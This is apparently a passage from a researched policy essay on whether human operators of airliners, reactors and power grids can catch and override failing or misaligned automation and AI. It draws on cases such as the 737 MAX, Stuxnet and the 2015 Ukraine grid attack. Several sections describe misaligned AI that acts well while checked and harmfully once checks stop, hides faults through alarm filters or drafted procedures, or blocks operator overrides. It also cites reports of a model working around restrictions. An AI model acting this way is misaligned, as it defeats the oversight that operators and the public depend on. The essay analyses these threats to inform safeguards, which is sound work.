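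The iced-up tubes gave false airspeeds for only about a minute. The procedure for this is essentially to set a known nose angle and engine power and hold them, but neither copilot connected it with the loss of airspeed readings. After the pilot flying pulled the nose up, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes before the failure and returned about a minute and a half after it. The aircraft was already stalled by then, and none of the three men diagnosed the stall.

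Investigators said the copilots had suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots' poor training* (2012). Neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. But other A330 and A340 crews had landed safely after the same fault, a temporary loss of airspeed readings in cruise.

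Nothing announced the problem on Asiana Airlines flight 214. On 6 July 2013, a captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying one into San Francisco with an instructor beside him. He selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed by adjusting the engines, into a "hold" mode in which it stopped moving the levers.

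From then on, only the pilots controlled the speed, and they were not watching it closely. The aircraft should have flown the last part of the approach at 137 knots, but slowed to little more than 100. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet and began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

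GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports Asiana's argument that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough. The NTSB put the crew's mistakes first, including unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, but it also blamed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it. A pilot could fly a 777 for years with the autothrottle protecting the speed and never learn that it doesn't always do so.

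Both crews held foreign licences, so neither accident is direct evidence about the American certificate, though US airlines fly the same models. The Air France crew knew that the automation had stopped but did not understand the state the aircraft was in, while the Asiana crew did not know that it had stopped. More time might not have saved either flight. Operators had more than two hours at Three Mile Island and most of an hour before the 2003 blackout, and still did not catch the faults in time.

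### Doctors who got used to AI

All this evidence concerns machinery that follows fixed rules. Comparable experiments on licensed pilots, reactor operators or grid operators using AI seem scarce, and the best-known evidence about AI comes from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. With AI, they found one in 25.3% of patients, which was no better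 than before the software was introduced.

Every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their ability is unlikely to have faded in three months, especially since they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when working without it. If so, the problem is closer to the mind-wandering in Casner's simulator study than to a loss of skill.

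The study has serious weaknesses. It compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres did almost twice as many of the study's examinations after that as before. These changes could have affected both the mix of patients and the pace of work. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck.

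A larger study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. The study wasn't randomised either, and it covered only one hospital. But it lasted much longer, so the Polish result looks like a warning of a possible decline rather than a reliable forecast.

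In both studies, doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI. A grid company that uses an AI dispatcher on every shift would give its operators no such practice, and neither study shows what happens without it.

### Why flying is still safe

Automated airliners do not crash often, even if pilots are this unreliable at catching faults. US airlines relied heavily on automation during their long run of safe years after the Colgan crash. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. But he also said that "automation has made aviation safer", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

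The two statements can both be true. At one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, the airline with 10,000 pilots would have 400 a year, and crews who handled 99% of them correctly would mishandle four. If the automation were ten times as reliable, there would be only 40 failures. Crews who had lost so much practice that they mishandled 5% of those would mishandle two, half as many as before, even though their error rate had risen fivefold. It would have to rise tenfold, to 10%, to cancel the gain from more reliable automation.

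The safety record measures pilots and machines together and doesn't show how many faults the pilots caught, so pilots could have lost skill even though the record is good. The record is therefore a weak argument for relying on a pilot to catch a fault in an AI system.

Licensing has better support from evidence that practice works, at least for some skills. Nearly all the short-haul first officers landed within the limits, and none of Casner's pilots practised the kind of navigation they did badly. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faulty instruments, since the pilots who had practised that did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators might help maintain both skills, which could make regular practice cheaper.

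Reactor operators are the best prepared of the three groups to notice a fault in time. They must repeat prescribed failure exercises, and the protection system gives them time to think in the fastest accidents. Pilots have regular simulator checks but may have only seconds to react. Grid operators may also have only seconds, and they can renew their credentials without a test of how they handle a failure.

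### What may be different about AI

The rare-failure calculation applies to any machine that usually works, so operators overseeing reliable AI will get just as little practice with failures. Automation bias should carry over too, because operators can come to trust an AI system the way Skitka's students trusted an aid that was right most of the time.

AI failures may be harder to recognise. An autopilot that disconnects normally sets off an alarm, and a broken altimeter shows a different reading from the one beside it. An AI system that has misjudged a situation may keep running and give a fluent explanation for its mistake. If it wrongly attributes a high voltage reading to a faulty sensor, a grid operator has a plausible reason to dismiss a reading that should alarm her. The students could have caught every wrong instruction by checking gauges that were always right. An operator who sees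 only an AI's summary of the network has no such check, so her employer would need to keep the original readings in front of her.

Simulator training will also be harder to design. Engineers can list many of the ways a fixed-rule controller might fail, although Qantas flight 72 showed that they can miss one. The list for a system that has learned from data would be much less complete, because such a system may fail in situations that look ordinary to a person. An update can also change the system's weaknesses, so an operator who has learned over two years when to distrust an AI dispatcher may have to start again when the vendor replaces it.

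The average of one failure in 12.5 years applies to faults that occur at random, whether or not anyone is paying attention. A misaligned AI would undermine this calculation because it might behave well while operators were checking its work and act against them once they had stopped. Years without a fault would then be poor evidence that the next shift was safe, even though they had persuaded the operators to stop checking.

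AI could also help people notice faults. A monitoring program works as well at 3 a.m. as at any other time, and one that ran on separate computers and took its own measurements might catch a controller's mistake in seconds. The operator would then be the last defence only when the controller and the monitor failed together. If they failed independently, that would happen far less than once in 12.5 years, and she would have even less practice dealing with it.

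## Can an operator override software that fails or resists?

To stop a fault she has noticed, an operator needs accurate information about the equipment from instruments that the faulty software cannot alter. She also needs a way to control the equipment that the software cannot block or undo. Finally, the equipment must have a tolerable state to fall back to once the software is off, and people must be able to bring it to that state in time.

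Information and a control path are practical versions of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The fallback should be considered separately because an operator will be reluctant to use even a switch that works perfectly if using it would cause a blackout.

### What is left when the software is off

A reactor operator has the simplest override, which is to trip the reactor. In the most common American design, electric coils hold the control rods above the core. Tripping the reactor cuts the power to the coils, and the rods fall in within a few seconds.

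On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled a reactor to shut down, but the two breakers that should have cut the power stuck closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it also triggered a second device in the breakers that the automatic signal did not use. The automatic shutdown had probably failed three days earlier as well, but nobody noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment.

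After an operator trips a reactor, the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of the full-power level. Water has to keep moving through the core to remove that heat, so software that controlled the cooling pumps could still do damage after the operator had shut the reactor down. A trip also means lost sales. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue in a day. But the owner can bear that loss, and grid operators keep enough power in reserve to replace their largest generator.

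An airline pilot has no equivalent of the trip switch, since the aircraft has to keep flying. Instead, she can fly it by hand with less help from the computers. On many A320s, a crew that lost every flight-control computer could still steer with the rudder pedals and the trim wheel. Airbus intended this backup to keep the aircraft steady while the crew restarted the computers, not to land it.

Grid operators can suspend automatic generation control and telephone the power stations. NERC's standard EOP-008 also requires them to have a plan for losing their control centre, with backup arrangements working within two hours. A second control centre protects well against a fire but poorly against faulty software if both centres run the same program.

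Suppose an AI system sends new instructions to 300 generators every five minutes, and an operator needs two minutes to phone each one. A single operator would take ten hours to contact them all. Ten operators would take one hour, and the AI would have sent 12 sets of instructions in that time. In practice, the operators would hold most generators steady and phone only the most important. That might work on a mild night, although it would cost more. On an evening when demand was rising quickly, they might have to cut off customers.

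### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to override software that kept reactivating. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up further. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

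Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column. This moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps on the back edge of the stabiliser. Pilots trim the aircraft by moving the stabiliser itself, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing. A stabiliser that is far out of position can overpower the elevators.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could respond in several ways:

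- **Electric trim.** Switches on her control wheel moved the stabiliser back. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds after she released them.
- **The control column.** She could pull back to raise the nose. After several MCAS activations, though, the elevators alone could no longer counter the stabiliser, according to FAA (2020).
- **The cutout switches.** Two switches beside the engine levers disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS, but it disabled the electric trim switches too. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a trim wheel by hand.

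On the previous 737 model, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim commands, so pilots could stop them and keep their own electric trim. Boeing changed the switches on the MAX so that either one disconnected both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric trim.

Pilots had little chance of working this out beforehand. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training for the new model, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

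On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 20 degrees too high on a flight to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to respond, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, tried turning it back on, saw the problem return and turned the motor off again. The crew used the trim wheel for the rest of the flight. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention using the cutout switches.

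The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation with electric trim, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The two pilots had more than 9,300 hours on 737s between them, but neither they nor the previous crew had read about MCAS in a manual.

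The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure, including using the cutout switches, if the stabiliser moved by itself. Ethiopian Airlines updated its manuals the same day, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain pulled back with a force of more than 90 pounds, according to the BEA. He corrected part of the movement with electric trim. When MCAS activated again, he countered that too. The crew then used the cutout switches, and the next MCAS command did not move the stabiliser.

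The switches had stopped the software but left the stabiliser where it was, still holding the nose down. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines stayed at takeoff power. As the aircraft sped up, the air pressed harder on the tail and made the trim wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

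The crew of flight 610 lacked the information they needed. The Ethiopian crew had enough information to find the right switches, and the switches worked, but the crew could not recover the aircraft from the state it was left in. They might have survived if they had reduced engine power, or if they had used electric trim to level the aircraft fully before cutting off the motor. The Lion Air crew on 28 October showed that pilots could handle the fault. But a procedure is a poor safeguard if it works only when crews do everything in the right order while several alarms are going off.

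Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would readily recognise when MCAS moved the stabiliser and would act immediately. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. The test pilots therefore had none of the failure's other symptoms, such as a stall warning that shook the control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Both crews who crashed faced all of these at once.

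The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each steep climb in the readings, and must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Its *Airworthiness Directives* notice replaced the 2018 directive, which had relied on such a procedure. The FAA, which also certificates American pilots, therefore decided to depend less on them in this case, while giving them better training and more information.

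### Stuxnet

The 737 MAX crews could at least tell that something was wrong. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, hid even that from the staff of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

The plant used centrifuges, fragile machines that spin very fast to separate one form of uranium from another. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, analysed the code and found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the false readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. A later version damaged the machines by changing their speed. Outside analysts estimate that the plant had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

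An alert, well-trained operator would have seen no reason on her screen to intervene. If she had intervened anyway, she might have failed, because the computer showing her false readings also controlled the valves. Staff could tell from the broken centrifuges that something was wrong, but only after the damage was done.

The best defence is an instrument whose readings do not pass through the suspect computer. For decades, NRC policy has called for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of a plant's digital protection system, though a company may propose another approach. The policy exists mainly because one software error could disable several backup channels. The same equipment would help an operator who suspected an AI controller of hiding something, unless someone had routed the readings through the AI to make them easier to use.

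Stuxnet showed that software can deceive operators and damage machinery at the same time. But it was not an AI system, and its makers wrote it for one type of plant, whose equipment they must have known in detail, so it is weak evidence of how likely an AI system is to do the same.

### Ukraine, 2015

Grid operators in Ukraine could see an attack happening but could not stop it. On 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three regional electricity distribution companies. At one company, staff watched the intruders move the cursor across a screen and open circuit breakers, while their own mouse did not respond. About 225,000 customers lost power.

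The intruders also wiped some of the companies' computers and disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not simply close the breakers again from the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Two months later the control centres were still not fully working, so staff had to operate some of the equipment manually.

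This override met all three conditions. The crews could see the breakers for themselves, the intruders could not stop a person from working them, and a grid run by hand was good enough for a while. But it required breakers that people could work by hand and enough people who knew how to do it. If 30 substations each take a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews will finish in three hours and two crews will need fifteen.

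American licensing does not protect this kind of fallback, because PER-003-2 does not cover the crews who visit substations. A company could have a certified operator at every required desk and still have no crew to send to a substation.

The Ukrainian companies also faced a simpler task than a transmission operator would, because they were reconnecting local customers to a high-voltage network that was still running. If that network had collapsed too, crews would have had to restart power stations and reconnect the lines in stages, which takes far more coordination than closing a breaker.

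### Screening people and screening software

Misaligned AI software might also obstruct an override because the override interferes with its aims. Regulators already screen people for the risk that they will misuse their access, separately from testing their skill.

Section 73.56 of the federal code requires a nuclear company to establish that anyone with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas is trustworthy and reliable. The company checks the person's identity, work history, credit and criminal records, and reputation, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The rule also covers people who never enter the plant but could affect its safety electronically.

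NERC's narrower standard, CIP-004, requires a grid company to confirm a person's identity and check seven years of criminal records before giving them access to its more important control systems. The company must repeat the check at least every seven years and remove a dismissed person's access within 24 hours. Airlines must check their pilots' criminal records.

An AI agent with remote access to a plant could do much of what section 73.56 is meant to prevent, but it has no work history to check, and a psychologist cannot usefully interview it. The rule refers to individuals. It would cover an engineer at an AI company who could log in to the plant, but probably not a colleague who trained the model and had no access.

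Other rules do apply to software and the companies that supply it:

| Industry | What the rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Companies must control the quality of safety equipment, including their suppliers' work, and protect important computers from cyberattack | A test of whether an AI model has unintended aims |
| Airliners | Manufacturers must show that flight software meets its requirements, with stricter testing where a failure could be catastrophic | An accepted way to do this for most software that has learned from data |
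| The grid | Companies must assess suppliers' security, check that software is genuine, and be able to cut off a supplier's remote access | Any test of how an AI model behaves once installed |

The grid rule on remote access covers connections between machines as well as people logging in, so if a supplier ran an AI dispatcher from its own data centre, a grid company would need a way to disconnect it. The rule would not help if the AI ran on the grid company's own computers.

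Authenticity checks have a similar gap. They are meant to catch impostors and files altered in transit from the supplier, so a misaligned model will pass if an honest supplier sends it unknowingly.

Some laws regulate AI developers directly. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. That could give a power company useful information about a supplier, but the law doesn't require a model to pass a test before the company connects it to a control system. No US rule for reactors, airliners or the grid appears to require the equivalent of section 73.56 for an AI model.

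Screening AI models would also differ from screening staff. Suppose one in 1,000 people who pass a check is dangerous. A company with 50 operators then has about a 5% chance of employing at least one, but the others may stop that person, as people did on the flydubai flight. If one in 1,000 AI models that pass a check is dangerous, a company that uses a single model has only a 0.1% chance of using a dangerous one. But a dangerous model could be at every desk on every shift, and in other companies' control rooms, with no independent colleague to restrain it.

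Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, took unintended actions, including working around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Neither organisation studied reactors, airliners or grids, so their findings do not show how an AI system would behave in a control room. They do suggest that a company should not rely on instructions alone to keep an AI system away from equipment if it could simply not connect the two.

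### AI that acts and AI that advises

An AI system with no connection to the controls cannot close a valve or reverse an operator's command, so it lacks the most direct way to resist an override. A company can verify that there is no connection by inspecting the wiring and permissions. But the system may still affect what the operator knows, and therefore whether she tries to intervene.

| What the AI does | How an override could fail | What would help |
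|---|---|---|
| Acts on the controls | The AI blocks or reverses the operator's command | A physical disconnect and separate manual controls |
| Recommends actions | The operator follows bad advice, or rejects her own correct judgement | The original readings, and time to check them |
| Filters alarms | The operator never learns of the fault | A full alarm list, and a few vital alarms that bypass the AI |
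| Writes procedures | The operator carries out a harmful step herself | Independent review and simulator tests before use |

Operators have good reason to want alarm filters, but a filter can affect whether they intervene even though it does not control the equipment. At Three Mile Island, a filter that reduced the flood of alarms to the five most important could have helped the crew a great deal, if it had kept the right five. FirstEnergy's alarm program could not open a breaker either, but when it stopped working in 2003, operators did not use their authority to shed load.

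Procedures could be a more serious weakness at a reactor, because operators train to follow them closely in an emergency. Suppose an AI system drafts a procedure that has the crew reduce cooling when a particular set of readings appears. Only licensed people would touch the controls, as the law requires, and they would cause damage by following the procedure. An engineer who reviewed the draft might catch the mistake, but her review would add little if she used the same AI system to check it.

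An AI that only advises is safer than one with direct control if the operator has other sources of information, because the operator can refuse the advice. A reactor operator with independent gauges can check an AI's diagnosis against them. A grid operator has a harder task because no single gauge shows whether a network of thousands of lines is secure, so she depends on software to combine the measurements. She could phone a neighbouring control room for a second opinion, but that opinion would be less useful if the control room used the same AI.

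### What a licence adds against misaligned AI

A licensing law makes some kinds of AI takeover harder. An AI system that only gives advice would have to deceive a trained operator, and over several days it would have to deceive every shift. An operator who became suspicious would have a recognised right to refuse its advice, and a duty to the regulator as well as to her employer. These obstacles are greater if crews tell each other about odd recommendations. The Lion Air captain who left the cutout switches out of his report shows how much can depend on what one crew tells the next.

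The obstacles are much weaker against an AI system that acts on the controls. An examination on the plant's normal systems does not show that a disconnect switch cuts every path to the equipment. The company would have to test that by disconnecting the AI while it was running and confirming that no command got through. It would also have to keep the AI from changing the backup system, or the operator might switch from one compromised program to another.

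Accidental faults happen both when the grid is strained and when it isn't, so operators will often have reserves to draw on when they turn the software off. A misaligned AI could behave normally until the coldest evening in January, when running the grid by hand would mean cutting off heat to thousands of homes. A drill in mild April weather would show that the switch worked, but not that an operator would be willing to use it under those conditions.

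## Do staffing rules hold when automation makes people look unnecessary?

A grid operator who is willing to switch off an AI system can't do so if her control-room job has been cut. Airliner crews provide the longest record of how automation affects such jobs. Automation has already eliminated the flight engineer's position, and manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls for part of the flight.

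### How airliners lost the flight engineer

On many large airliners of the 1940s, a flight engineer watched the engines, fuel and other systems while two pilots flew. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces how the job became compulsory and then stopped being so. In 1947, after a series of accidents, President Truman set up a board to investigate air safety. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the rules, required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

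The FAA's old weight limit required a flight engineer on an 81,000-pound aircraft even if automation left the engineer little to do. In 1965 the FAA replaced the limit, for newly certified aircraft, with a test of the crew's workload, which remains in section 25.1523 of its regulations. Manufacturers could then remove the engineer from new designs by reducing the crew's workload. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

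Union contracts kept a third person in some cockpits after the law had stopped requiring one. In 1970 arbitrators gave United's pilots a three-person crew on the 737, and several other airlines followed. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when it cut the crew to two, but they accepted two in the 1979 settlement. By then United and Western were the only US airlines still flying the 737 with three.

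In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, later renamed the MD-80, to fly with two pilots. The pilots' union ALPA objected, and an agreement to set up a presidential task force averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed McLucas, a former head of the FAA, along with a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

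### Two people or three

ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member relieved the pilots when the workload was high, helped if one of them fell ill and helped spot other aircraft. They also doubted that the new automation was as reliable as its makers promised. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had cut the workload, and that a third person with little to do could get bored and distract the others. ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary, so both sides accepted that evidence could resolve the dispute.

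The task force held ten days of hearings, and its members rode in cockpits on dozens of flights. Its staff compiled a list of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
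| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Most of the large apparent advantage for two-person crews in the first row came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were largely turbulence injuries. The two crew-related rows favour different crew sizes because aircraft with three-person crews made longer flights, averaging about 1.8 hours compared with 0.9 for two-person crews. The task force preferred to count departures, since most accidents happen near airports. Neither crew-related difference was statistically significant.

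Reports of near misses were no more conclusive. When three-person crews saw another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases. About a third would be expected if all three looked equally hard, and a pilot might have seen it a moment later anyway. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, but had fewer near misses per departure. All these reports were voluntary, so the task force gave them little weight.

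It concluded unanimously that adding a third crew member to the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety", and that the same was probably true of the 757 and 767. The safety records of two- and three-person crews were statistically indistinguishable, but there were only 74 crew-related accidents, probably too few to show a difference even if a third crew member prevented one in ten.

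McLucas and colleagues also recommended that every first officer hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the same grade as the captain's. Their recommendation to allow two-pilot crews saved airlines money, and airlines were soon flying 757s and 767s that way. The certificate requirement raised airlines' costs and took effect about three decades later, in 2013, after the Colgan crash had persuaded Congress to act.

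### The record since 1981

The new two-person aircraft turned out to be safe. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists how often accidents destroyed each type of aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. The MD-80 and its successor, the MD-90, had 0.78 such accidents per million departures, compared with 1.25 for the older 727, which had a crew of three. The rate was 0.55 for the 767 and 0.28 for the 757. The Airbus A310, also designed for two, was an exception at 2.52.

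These aircraft differ in much more than the size of their crews. Airbus' *Accident Rates* attributes a 91% drop in fatal loss-of-control accidents between two generations of airliners partly to flight-envelope protection, and both generations normally flew with two pilots. The record therefore shows that two pilots can fly very safely, but not whether a flight engineer would have prevented some of the remaining accidents.

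ALPA now calls two pilots the most important safety feature on an airliner. Freeze writes in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in the union's magazine, that the union accepted two-person crews only after testing had proved them safe. The union may be right about the second pilot even if it was wrong about the flight engineer, because two pilots could still check each other's work after the engineer left, while a pilot flying alone has nobody to do that.

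### One pilot in cruise

On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. Europe already lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes. Under a new proposal called extended minimum crew operations, there would be only two pilots, and one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone for around two and a half hours at a time.

Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault presented single-pilot operation during cruise as an answer to pilot shortages and a way to improve rest, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. EASA was then considering it for as early as 2027. Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reported that Airbus said it was not studying flights with one pilot throughout.

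EASA had been researching smaller crews since 2021, according to *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert). *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results for flights with one pilot on duty during cruise. The researchers compared how two pilots would handle about two dozen situations, such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, with how one pilot would handle them while the other slept. They also interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

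The first hazard is that the pilot flying might collapse, or become confused without collapsing. In an earlier simulator study, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would find a collapsed pilot seven or eight minutes late on average. Most cargo flights have no flight attendants.

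Fatigue is a more ordinary danger. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, so under the study's proposal the woken pilot would not fly or make decisions at first. Most pilots in one experiment found a fixed waiting period hard to follow, and some thought it unrealistic in an emergency, especially for a captain. Some emergencies allow no wait. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

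Pilots flying alone also have no second pilot to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew found the mistake only after the second pilot came back. Toilet breaks become a safety problem too, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours and a pilot flying alone could not leave the seat.

Although other results were bad, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments were also small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of planned equipment, so the study did not show that a well-designed one-pilot cruise would be dangerous. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

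Before reconsidering, EASA wants what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce the pilot's workload, monitor alertness and incapacitation, and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the technology on flights with two pilots. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects advanced projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may stay in research for some years as a result.

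The study also found that airlines could save little money under present rules. Limits on working hours force airlines to carry extra pilots on long flights, and Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would keep those limits. If regulators relaxed the limits for crews who slept in turns, airlines could drop the third pilot. Changing the limits could therefore affect staffing as much as changing the two-pilot rule.

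### One pilot from takeoff to landing

Some small jets already fly with one pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, consider what large airliners would need to do the same. They cite American figures from the 1980s, when 51 pilots became incapacitated in scheduled airline flying and another pilot landed safely every time. In charter and similar flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

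Milder incapacitation is much more common. Pilots who answered the project's survey had noticed a colleague's subtle incapacitation, which probably includes severe tiredness, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, that is one or two cases a year.

Near the ground, equipment would have to detect a pilot's collapse almost instantly. The aircraft would then have to complete or abandon the takeoff, or choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would, in practice, need to be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, which is close to the role the NRC proposes for operators of the safest microreactors.

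A single-pilot airliner is an unstable compromise, because once the aircraft can fly itself safely after the pilot collapses, an airline has an obvious reason to ask why it needs the pilot. A pilot on the ground could help, but assigning one to each flight would save nothing, and one shared among several flights might face two emergencies at once.

In 2018 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a measure supporting research on cargo flights with a single pilot or a remote one. Freeze complains that a committee had added it without a hearing. Supporters of the Air Line Pilots Association sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours, and the final law left out the measure.

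### What "equivalent safety" protects

EASA would allow one pilot if the flight were at least as safe as "today's two-pilot operations". A test like this protects the second pilot only until machines improve enough to meet it, because it excludes any reason other than safety for having a person there.

Whether single-pilot flight passes a safety test also depends on what it is compared with. There is now one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026). Suppose a smart cockpit would reduce that to one in 12 million with two pilots and one in 6 million with one. Single-pilot flight would pass a comparison with today's flights because it would be slightly safer, but it would be twice as risky as flying with two pilots in the same cockpit. The 1981 task force asked the stricter question of whether a third person would make the same new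 aircraft safer. If EASA first gets smart cockpits into service with two pilots, and then compares single-pilot flights with those, its test will be equally strict.

Flight records cannot show in advance whether single-pilot flying is safe enough. To be 95% confident of matching a rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, an airline would need about 17 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident. A trial with 100 aircraft making two flights a day would take about 230 years. Regulators will therefore have to rely on analysis and simulators, and their decision will depend heavily on who has the burden of proof.

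In 1981 the lack of a clear difference between crews of two and three counted in favour of removing the flight engineer, but in 2025 the second pilot was kept partly because nobody had proved that one pilot was as safe as two. The difference was reasonable because two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures in the United States by 1981, while no large airliner had flown passengers under the new proposal. But a regulator that wanted a different answer could get one from the same uncertain evidence by moving the burden of proof.

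### Who can change each rule

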